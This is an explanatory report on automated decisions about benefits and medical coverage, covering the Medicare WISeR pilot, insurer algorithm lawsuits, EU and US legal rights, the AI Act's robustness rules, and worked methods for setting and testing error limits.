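*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes CMS's warnings to four of the six companies, which were in a second batch of records. Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters, and some of Virtix's letters were blank or incomplete. Patients can't contest a reason they haven't been given, so these failures also made any wrong refusals harder to correct.

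Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews. Innovaccer, which handled Ohio, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request until the software was ready. That is a good fallback for patients, since Medicare pays for any unnecessary treatment and nobody has to wait in pain. But Innovaccer's online portal opened late, and doctors in Ohio still reported long waits.

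The delays seriously affected some patients. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who couldn't walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a refusal and another four for approval, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In New Jersey, a patient who needed a procedure for back pain went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived, the patient's doctor told CBS News. *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) reports that some patients in Washington were refused a nerve stimulator for incontinence and that contesting such a refusal can take weeks.

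It is much less clear that AI caused the errors. A radiologist in Oklahoma documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. Doctors suspect that AI garbled such details, but a rushed human reviewer could make the same mistake. The head of Humata Health, which handles the requests in Oklahoma, said he hadn't heard of any such AI errors and that the system immediately approves 88% of the requests that the clinical data supports. Outsiders can't check either account, because little is public about how the companies' systems work.

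The best evidence on the programme's overall effect comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% relative to other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that the use of services that needed no approval didn't change significantly, which makes it likely that WISeR caused the fall. But Neprash says it's impossible to tell from the data whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals and follow up the patients.

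The programme's future is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but Congress left the ban out of a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

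### Insurers' algorithms in court

Private insurers face lawsuits over similar reviews. The best known is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which families of deceased patients filed in 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing her with past patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that doctors thought necessary, and that the tool was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue, without deciding whether the tool was accurate.

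A lawsuit against Cigna concerns a simpler tool, PxDx, which uses fixed rules to compare a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it. ProPublica (2023) reported that Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that account and says the tool speeds up payment for routine procedures. If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, so their review gave patients almost no protection.

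### Why appeals correct few errors

If 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct

0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of the errors

The other 92% of wrongful refusals stand. If every justified appeal succeeded, the share corrected would rise only from 8% to 10%. Doubling the number of wrongly refused people who appeal would raise it to 16%. An agency that wants appeals to correct more errors should therefore start by making them easier to file.

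Some people don't appeal because they don't know that the decision was wrong or that they can challenge it. Others are too ill, can't get the documents, or can't wait for a result. The people a wrongful refusal hurts most are often the least able to challenge it. When Michigan reviewed unemployment fraud penalties that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them.

A successful appeal usually corrects only one case. If a faulty rule caused the mistake, everyone else the rule affected has to appeal separately, unless the agency looks for the cause and reopens similar cases.

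### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the share of all refusals that are wrong. As an illustration, two fictional agencies each refuse 1,000 people, and their appeal panels never make a mistake.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 800 |
| Appeals against wrongful refusals | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 20 | 20 |
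| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 10% | 80% |
| Share of errors corrected | 80% | 10% |

Both agencies would publish the same appeal statistics, although Agency A makes few mistakes and corrects most of them, while Agency B is wrong about most of the people it refuses and corrects hardly any of its mistakes. The statistics can match because wrongly refused people nearly always appeal at Agency A and rarely do at Agency B.

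The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. The figure is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it doesn't measure the tool's accuracy.

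Official data on Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, show a similar pattern. In 2023, patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reviewed on appeal, according to KFF's analysis of CMS data. Appeals therefore changed the result of 9.6% of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817). The figures cover all requests for advance approval, whether or not an insurer used an algorithm.

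The US health department audited a set of refusals and reported in 2022 that insurers should have granted 13% of the requests, according to Vollers's article for Stateline. This figure and the 81.7% can both be right, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an insurer may reverse a refusal that was correct on the evidence available once the doctor sends a missing test result. The audit is the better guide to how often refusals are wrong, because it included refusals that nobody had appealed.

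### Rights under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefits or refusing them a loan would normally count, but recommending a film would not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene.

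Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies seemed able to avoid it by having one company calculate a score and an employee at another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A person can now challenge the scoring company as well as the lender, but still has to show how much the score mattered, which is hard to do from outside. If a reviewer really does weigh other evidence, Article 22 doesn't apply.

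The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula wasn't enough. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, for example that a higher income would have led to approval. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

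Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when someone uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects a person. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision or a human review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

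None of these rights would have been enough for the Dutch parents. A parent might have learned why the model selected her and had an official review her case, but the official would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule. She needed a court willing to question the rule itself.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also settle a legal dispute in companies' favour by letting them rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Amending the GDPR requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

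*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the US about decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants significantly preferred human decision-makers in three of the four cases, often because a human can consider circumstances that the data leaves out.

### Due process in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to notice and a hearing before the government ends their benefits. If Indiana had given Omega Young a proper hearing first, she could have explained that she was in hospital.

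The court limited this principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest against the government's, including the cost of extra safeguards, and considered the risk of a wrong decision and how much those safeguards would reduce it. It held that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because disability benefits don't depend on financial need. A system's error rate can therefore affect what safeguards the government owes people, but a claimant may struggle to prove that rate if the agency keeps its data secret.

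A more specific federal law, from 1988, bars agencies from cutting off benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the information and given the person a chance to respond. The Contrarian argues that agencies often follow such rules only formally, for example by sending a notice that gives as its reason a code nobody can contest, and that the rules have little effect unless somebody sues. Kevin De Liban, a legal-aid lawyer, sued in Arkansas, where a court struck down the use of an algorithm that had cut home care for disabled people.

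Due process binds the government, so people refused by private companies have to rely on other laws. Lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a 2024 federal rule against using AI as the sole basis for denying medical care. Colorado went further and passed a law guaranteeing notice, an explanation and human review for automated decisions in several fields. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law brought by a company owned by Elon Musk. Within weeks the state had weakened the law, although no court had ruled on it.

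## What the law requires

Rights to an explanation or an appeal help people only after a decision about them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also tries to prevent bad decisions, by treating AI systems as products that must meet requirements before anyone sells or uses them. The strictest requirements, including robustness, apply to high-risk systems. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, which develops the system, and some apply to the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds and uses its own system is both. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

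### Which systems are high-risk

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle rules, which the EU intends to align with the Act.

A system on the list can avoid the high-risk category if it does only a minor job, such as sorting documents for an assessor, but not if it profiles people. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the postponement, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Under the draft, human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so a model that scores loan applicants would stay in the category even if a loan officer decided every case. That seems right,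 given how often reviewers miss a system's errors.

The Act has a large gap. It defines AI by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, and Nolte and colleagues take this to exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt used simple division, so a similar scheme in the EU would fall outside the Act. A largely rule-based system like Michigan's MiDAS might too.

### Article 15, clause by clause

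The robustness requirement is in Article 15 (the full text is in the European Commission's *Article 15*). Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. It gives no numbers, and the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The EU therefore adopted the requirement before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance.

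Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the provider must also state there the level of robustness that it tested. The instructions go to the deployer, and a claimant has no right under Article 15 to see them.

Paragraph 4 sets out the core robustness requirement. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. A provider therefore has to plan for claimants who misunderstand a question as well as for server failures.

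The same paragraph of Article 15 says that providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. If a benefits system loses its connection to the tax database, it could keep paying everyone, stop paying everyone, or pass new cases to staff. These fallbacks have very different consequences for someone with no savings, but Article 15 doesn't specify how a system should fail.

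Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect the system's later inputs. This wording leaves out models that stay fixed after training, although a lender's fixed credit model can also create a feedback loop. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider may have to deal with such loops anyway, because they can reduce the accuracy that paragraph 1 requires.

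Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" to deliberate attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, whereas the standard for accidents is "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for accidents is stricter because providers have more control over them. Providers do have more control over software bugs, but not over a recession, which can damage a credit model more than most attackers could.

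### What the wording leaves open

"Appropriate" sounds like a lower standard than "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the first as a general principle and the second as its specific meaning for robustness. They add that providers must balance the Act's requirements against each other and may leave some risk if it is acceptable. On that reading, a provider need not make every available improvement, and the practical difference between the two phrases may be small.

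It is also unclear how a provider should test a whole system, since most research on robustness concerns models. Nolte and colleagues propose assessing each component separately and combining the results. Suppose a system has three components, each of which fails in 2% of cases, and any failure makes the decision wrong. The system is wrong 2% of the time if all three fail in the same cases, but 6% of the time if no two fail in the same case. The provider can't tell which is true from the separate results. Waymo's school-bus fault came from the combination of two parts, so a provider needs to test the assembled system as well.

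The Act's "system" covers only part of the process that produces a decision. It can include databases and the user interface, but a claimant may also depend on a caseworker, a letter and an appeal.

The choice of metric can make the same system look robust or fragile. The Commission has told the standards bodies that "accuracy" means a system's ability to do its job, not only the share of cases it gets right (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*). That leaves providers with many metrics to choose from. In the fictional fraud check, the change in wage reports doubled the number of honest people flagged but left the share of fraudulent recipients flagged at 90%. A provider that reported only that share could claim the change had no effect. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers might select favourable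 metrics, and want the standards to limit their choice.

The Act doesn't define "consistent" either. Researchers often measure consistency over time by the variance of a metric, which is the average squared distance from its mean. But variance doesn't depend on the order of the values. A system whose accuracy over four quarters is 94%, 92%, 90% and 88% has a variance of 5, and so does a system with the same figures in the order 90%, 94%, 88% and 92%. The first system is getting steadily worse, while the second may only be fluctuating. Some fluctuation is unavoidable, and how much is acceptable depends on the use. The Act also leaves "lifecycle" undefined, so it is unclear how far back into the design stage the duty reaches.

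### Risk management, oversight and deployers

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The provider therefore can't choose favourable metrics after seeing the results, but it can still set an easy target.

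Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. But awareness alone is a weak protection, as the trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan showed. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors.

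A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. But the same resemblance may mislead both people if they only compare the same photos.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. An agency that fed a model employment records more than a year old might breach this duty. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

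### Performance for a particular person

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to report more than average accuracy. In their technical documentation for regulators, providers must include the system's accuracy for "specific persons" on whom it is meant to be used, and they must give deployers similar information "when appropriate". The researchers propose that providers meet this requirement by measuring predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models about the same person.

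The conflict ratio is the share of comparable models that disagree with the majority. If 60 of 200 models rate an applicant as a bad risk and 140 rate her as a good one, her conflict ratio is 0.3. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen value δ. A deployer could use the conflict ratio to decide which cases to pass to a human reviewer, and δ-ambiguity to estimate how many there would be.

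A provider would first need a set of comparable models. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained decision trees with different settings and tested several ways of varying the data. When every model learned from the same data, the set missed much of the disagreement. Resampling the data for each model captured much more of it, even with only 200 models. With 500 models trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 48% of people would get a different result from at least one model. A complete search of more than two million simple decision trees raised that only to 52%. Measuring disagreement therefore takes little enough computation for most providers to do it, at least with models of this kind.

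The legal argument is weaker than the technical one. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for each age group or nationality. Nolte and colleagues connect the phrase to research on error rates in different groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the individuals and that the provider may not know who they will be. They also accept that their advice to deployers goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

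The conflict ratio doesn't measure accuracy for an individual either, since all the models may make the same mistake. It also depends on which models count as comparable. In an experiment on predicting employment, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and the researchers accepted any model within ten percentage points of it. A model that was right only 68% of the time could therefore count, but its disagreement is a poor reason to doubt the best one. Marx and colleagues used a limit of one percentage point for their main COMPAS figures.

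Providers can now report figures for each group more easily. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act let deployers, as well as providers, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias when no other data would do. Both must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

### The missing standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which Europe's standards bodies write and the Commission approves. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but they matter because providers assess their own compliance for most listed uses other than biometrics.

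The standards were originally due in April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. A standard on quality management came out in 2026, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. Drafts on risk management (CEN and CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*) went out for consultation in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is good enough.

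The standard most relevant to Article 15, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, is further behind. It had completed the committee stage by May 2026, according to the Serbian standards body (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*). Its published scope lists terminology, "high-level horizontal requirements", and a method for adapting them to particular fields. Horizontal requirements apply to every sector, so they are unlikely to include, for example, a maximum error rate for benefit decisions.

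The number of standards is also unsettled. The German standards body, DIN, lists a draft of prEN 18229-2 dated January 2027 (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*). Its title still refers to accuracy and robustness, but its summary describes a standard on transparency. In August 2026, DIN also opened separate projects for robustness and accuracy. The committee may therefore be splitting the original standard, which would give providers less time to prepare.

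### The postponement

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements for listed uses, such as benefits, credit and hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 are unchanged.

The case for delay is that providers couldn't know how to comply. The standards and guidance were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. A small company might have spent heavily on one interpretation of "appropriate" and then had to start again when the standard appeared. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case welcomes the certainty of fixed dates but points out that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work required.

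The main argument against the delay is that people affected by these systems go without protection in the meantime. The EU's data-protection authorities raised this concern in a joint opinion in January 2026. Agencies also don't need a technical standard to carry out several of the postponed duties, such as keeping logs, training reviewers and suspending a system that is harming people. The EU could have kept those duties on schedule and postponed only the ones that need agreed measurements.

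The exemption for older systems can extend the delay well past the new date. If a provider puts a system on the market before then, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The European Union confirmed in the amending regulation that one such unit exempts later units of the same type. A lender could therefore keep using a credit model put on the market in November 2027 indefinitely, without the model meeting Article 15. The lender would also have a reason not to redesign the model, even as its customers became less like the people in the training data. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

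### Rules outside the EU

Other countries' rules rarely set a minimum accuracy either. They differ more in which systems they cover and in whether an organisation can avoid them by adding a human reviewer.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Cover fixed rules? | Can human review exempt a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | No | Not by itself |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Federal departments | Yes | No |
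| US memorandum on federal AI | Federal agencies | No | Not if the output is the main basis for the decision |
| California's privacy regulations | Businesses | Yes | Yes, if the review is thorough |
| US medical-device law | Manufacturers | Yes | Sometimes |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a scheme like Australia's Robodebt would fall under it. Before launch, a department must test its data for bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair, and afterwards it must monitor the results. The requirements increase over four levels of impact, which depend partly on how long the harm would last and whether it is reversible. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. A department must also consult its lawyers from the start. Legal advice would have been more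 relevant to Robodebt than a data test, but officials could still have ignored it.

In the US, the White House budget office issued a memorandum in April 2025 (M-25-21) on AI that federal agencies use for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test each system for the results they expect in real use, then monitor for changes in the system, its data or its setting. If a vendor won't reveal its model, the agency must test it in another way, such as submitting cases and checking the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

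California's privacy agency regulates automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already automate these decisions must comply from January 2027. The regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. To stay outside them, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These criteria describe serious review well, but a business doesn't have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The regulations are also vague about performance. An employer can deny applicants the right to opt out of a hiring tool if, among other conditions, the tool "works" for the employer's purpose.

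US medical-device rules are the most specific about how a model must perform after an update. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a model in advance. Its plan must describe the changes, the data and tests it will use, and the results each new version must achieve. If a version falls short, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer proposes the targets, but the FDA sees them before anyone knows the results. Similarly, under the AI Act, a provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it planned and documented at the first one.

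However, US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption relies on clinicians who can check the advice to notice when it is wrong. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors could check ChatGPT's recommendations against the full case descriptions, but the errors still misled them.

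## Setting, testing and monitoring a robustness requirement

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but gives no numbers, so whoever builds or buys a decision system has to choose them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply methods from machine engineering to this problem. They argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid once the system or its conditions change materially. For a system that decides about people, the requirement should also state who could be harmed and what the organisation will do if the system misses the target.

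### From the harm to a number

The fictional agency from the earlier example pays a benefit to 100,000 people, of whom 99,000 are honest. Once a year it runs a fraud check on everyone, and its learned model flags 4,950 honest people and 900 fraudulent ones. Suppose that staff now review every flag and decide whether to suspend the person's payments. The agency could write this requirement:

| Part | Requirement |
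|---|---|
| Harm | An honest recipient's payments stop because of the check, even if the agency repays her later |
| People exposed | All honest recipients, in each of ten regions |
| Conditions | Normal operation, and again after every update to the model, the data it receives or the review procedure |
| Tolerated rate | At most 1 wrongful suspension per 1,000 honest recipients a year, in every region |
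| If the rate is higher | Suspensions stop, payments resume, and the agency reopens every suspension since the fault began |

The limit on the rate of wrongful suspensions is based on how bad they are compared with missed frauds. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed fraud, stopping 900 frauds justifies at most 225 wrongful suspensions, or 2.3 per 1,000 honest people. A limit of 1 per 1,000 allows 99 and leaves a margin, because the four-to-one ratio is only a judgement. Someone who thought a wrongful suspension was 20 times as bad would accept at most 45 and would find this limit too lax.

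The 0.1% limit applies to the whole decision system. The model flags 5% of honest people, so the reviewers have to clear at least 98% of the honest people it flags (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). The company that built the model can't promise that the reviewers will do this, and testing the model alone can't show whether they do.

The requirement also needs to state the period its limit covers. If the agency ran the check every month and allowed 1 wrongful suspension per 1,000 each time, the total could reach about 12 per 1,000 a year. The agency also needs to set a minimum for the fraud it detects, because a check that suspended nobody would meet the limit. If one wrongful suspension counts as much as four frauds, 99 wrongful suspensions are justified only if the check stops at least 396 frauds.

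### How many cases a test needs

If a test on 3,000 honest cases produces no wrongful suspensions, the agency can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of wrongful suspensions is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Showing this separately for each of ten regions takes 30,000 cases, and the agency needs new ones after each update.

The agency doesn't have to investigate 30,000 people, because only those whom reviewers would suspend can be wrongfully suspended. In each region it can draw about 3,030 recipients at random, about 3,000 of them honest, and run them through the check. The model will flag about 177. Reviewers then handle those files as usual, preferably without knowing that this is a test, and the agency thoroughly investigates only the people they would have suspended.

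A test that allows no failures is hard to pass, even for a good system. If a system's true rate of wrongful suspensions is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it has a 74% chance of making none in one region's 3,000 cases, but a 5% chance of making none across all ten regions. A larger test can allow a few failures and still give the same confidence. With about 7,750 honest cases per region and up to three wrongful suspensions allowed in each, this system would pass in all ten regions about 92% of the time. But a region has only about 9,900 honest recipients, so the agency would have to test most of them.

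### When the test leaves a condition out

Suppose the agency skips one region, where many people do seasonal work. The true rate is 0.2 wrongful suspensions per 1,000 in the nine regions it tests and 5 per 1,000 in the one it skips. The test will probably go well, but it won't measure how the system treats the seasonal workers in the skipped region. With no tested cases from that region, the rule of three gives no upper limit on its rate.

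Adding the region to one pooled test wouldn't solve the problem, because the average across ten regions of equal size is 0.68 wrongful suspensions per 1,000 honest people. That is within the limit, although the rate in this region is five times the limit. A separate test of 3,000 honest people there would find about 15 wrongful suspensions.

The condition missing from a test can also be a change over time. In the earlier example, employers changed how they report wages and the model's false-positive rate doubled to 10%. If reviewers still clear 98% of the honest people it flags, wrongful suspensions rise to 2 per 1,000 honest people. A test on last year's wage reports would miss this increase, however many cases it included. The agency may not know about the change, since the employers made it.

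### What each kind of test can prove

In the easiest test, the agency trains the model without data from one region or the latest year, then tests it on that held-out data. A good result is evidence about that region or year, but not about a change that hasn't happened yet. For fraud, the held-out data also contains outcomes only for people who were investigated.

In a stress test, the agency changes the inputs on purpose. It might delete one month of wages from the records of people known to be honest, then count how many it would now suspend. This is a form of what Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing, which they describe doing in three ways, by running many more cases, corrupting the inputs, or making the operating conditions worse, for example with a faulty database connection. Random testing may rarely produce the conditions behind the worst failures, so creating them deliberately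 saves time.

However, the failure rate in normal use depends on both the failure rate under stress and how often that stress occurs. If 20% of honest people with a missing month would lose their benefit, and 1 honest person in 400 has a missing month, this fault adds 0.5 wrongful suspensions per 1,000 honest people, which is half of the agency's limit. The agency has to know how often months go missing to calculate this.

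A simulation generates both the cases and the correct answers. The agency can use simulations to test rare combinations, such as a recipient who changes her job, region and surname in the same month, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. Simulations are most useful for studying how faults spread. Pan and colleagues describe one in which researchers injected errors into the perception software of a driverless car. A statistical model in which one component's error could trigger another's fitted the results better than models that treated each component's errors as independent.

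In silent running, the new system handles live cases alongside the old process, but nobody acts on the new system's output. This tests the real data feed, including its delays and gaps, without putting anyone at risk. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

Silent running can't show how people respond to the output. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that the benefits of acting on a model's signals, and the unnecessary reviews those signals cause, need a separate comparison. In the fraud check, silent running would measure how many honest people the model flags, but not how many of them the reviewers clear, unless the reviewers also worked through the silent flags.

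A staged release starts with a small group of real cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance. This matters because an organisation that has already paid for a launch has a motive to explain away bad results.

Penda, a primary-care provider, used both methods for a language-model tool that shows clinicians red, yellow or green alerts. One group of clinicians saw the alerts. For the other group, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so that Penda could compare the two groups. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that people who watched clinicians at work then found that slow computer systems were delaying the feedback, which testing before the launch had missed.

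Amsterdam's Smart Check shows what a live trial can add to careful testing. The city trained a model to select welfare applications for investigation, using 15 facts about each applicant and the results of 3,400 past investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in tests in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team reweighted the training cases until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

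The city then tried the model on real applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. One possible reason for the remaining biases is that the model was trained on data about people whom staff had chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot scored new applicants.

### Why watching the inputs is not enough

After release, the easiest thing to monitor is whether the inputs have changed, because the agency has them at once. A common measure is the population stability index:

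index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If the share of recipients with irregular wages rises from 20% to 40%, the index is

0.2 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) + (−0.2) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20

A common rule of thumb is to investigate any shift score above 0.1. But if the check wrongly suspends 0.5 in every 1,000 honest people in both groups, a change in the groups' proportions doesn't change the error rate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) warns that methods based on detecting shifts raise false alarms in such cases.

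Concept shift can produce the opposite case, which is more dangerous. Suppose parliament decides that recipients may keep gifts from relatives, but nobody updates the check. Each year the check leads to the suspension of 200 people whose only offence under the old rule was receiving undeclared gifts. Their bank records look the same as before, so the index stays at zero. But all 200 now count as honest, and they alone bring the rate to about 2 per 1,000.

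Organisations often monitor inputs because outcomes arrive late, but changes in inputs correlate only weakly with losses in performance (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changed inputs and for worse performance, with a stated limit on how much performance may decline. With separate tests, a change in inputs is a reason to check for errors but is not treated as evidence of them.

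### Audits and late outcomes

To measure errors directly, the agency has to investigate a random sample of its decisions. For wrongful suspensions, it should sample the people it suspended, including those who never appealed. The investigators need information that the reviewers didn't have, or they may make the same mistakes.

The sample should also include people whom the model didn't flag. Otherwise, the agency would never learn about a new type of fraud that the model doesn't recognise. But of the 94,150 people the model doesn't flag, only 100 have committed fraud, so an audit of 1,000 would find about one. The other 999 would have to produce documents despite having done nothing wrong, so the agency should ask for as little as possible and keep paying everyone during the audit.

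Recent decisions can look better than they are because some errors take months to discover. Suppose the agency discovers only a quarter of wrongful suspensions within two months. If it has found 10 from January by the end of March, the true number is probably about 40. The agency should therefore group errors by the month of the decision rather than the month of the correction, and adjust recent figures for errors it hasn't discovered yet.

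### Setting the alarm

An alarm limit is the number of errors at which the agency must act. If the agency spreads its checks evenly over the year, it covers about 8,250 honest people a month. Suppose the system normally makes about four wrongful suspensions a month, half the tolerated rate, and the agency learns of each one promptly. A limit of nine a month would catch a rise to 2 per 1,000 in the first month 98% of the time, but chance alone would also set off the alarm in about one year in four. A limit of 13 would reduce false alarms to fewer than one per hundred years, but would catch the same rise in the first month only 84% of the time.

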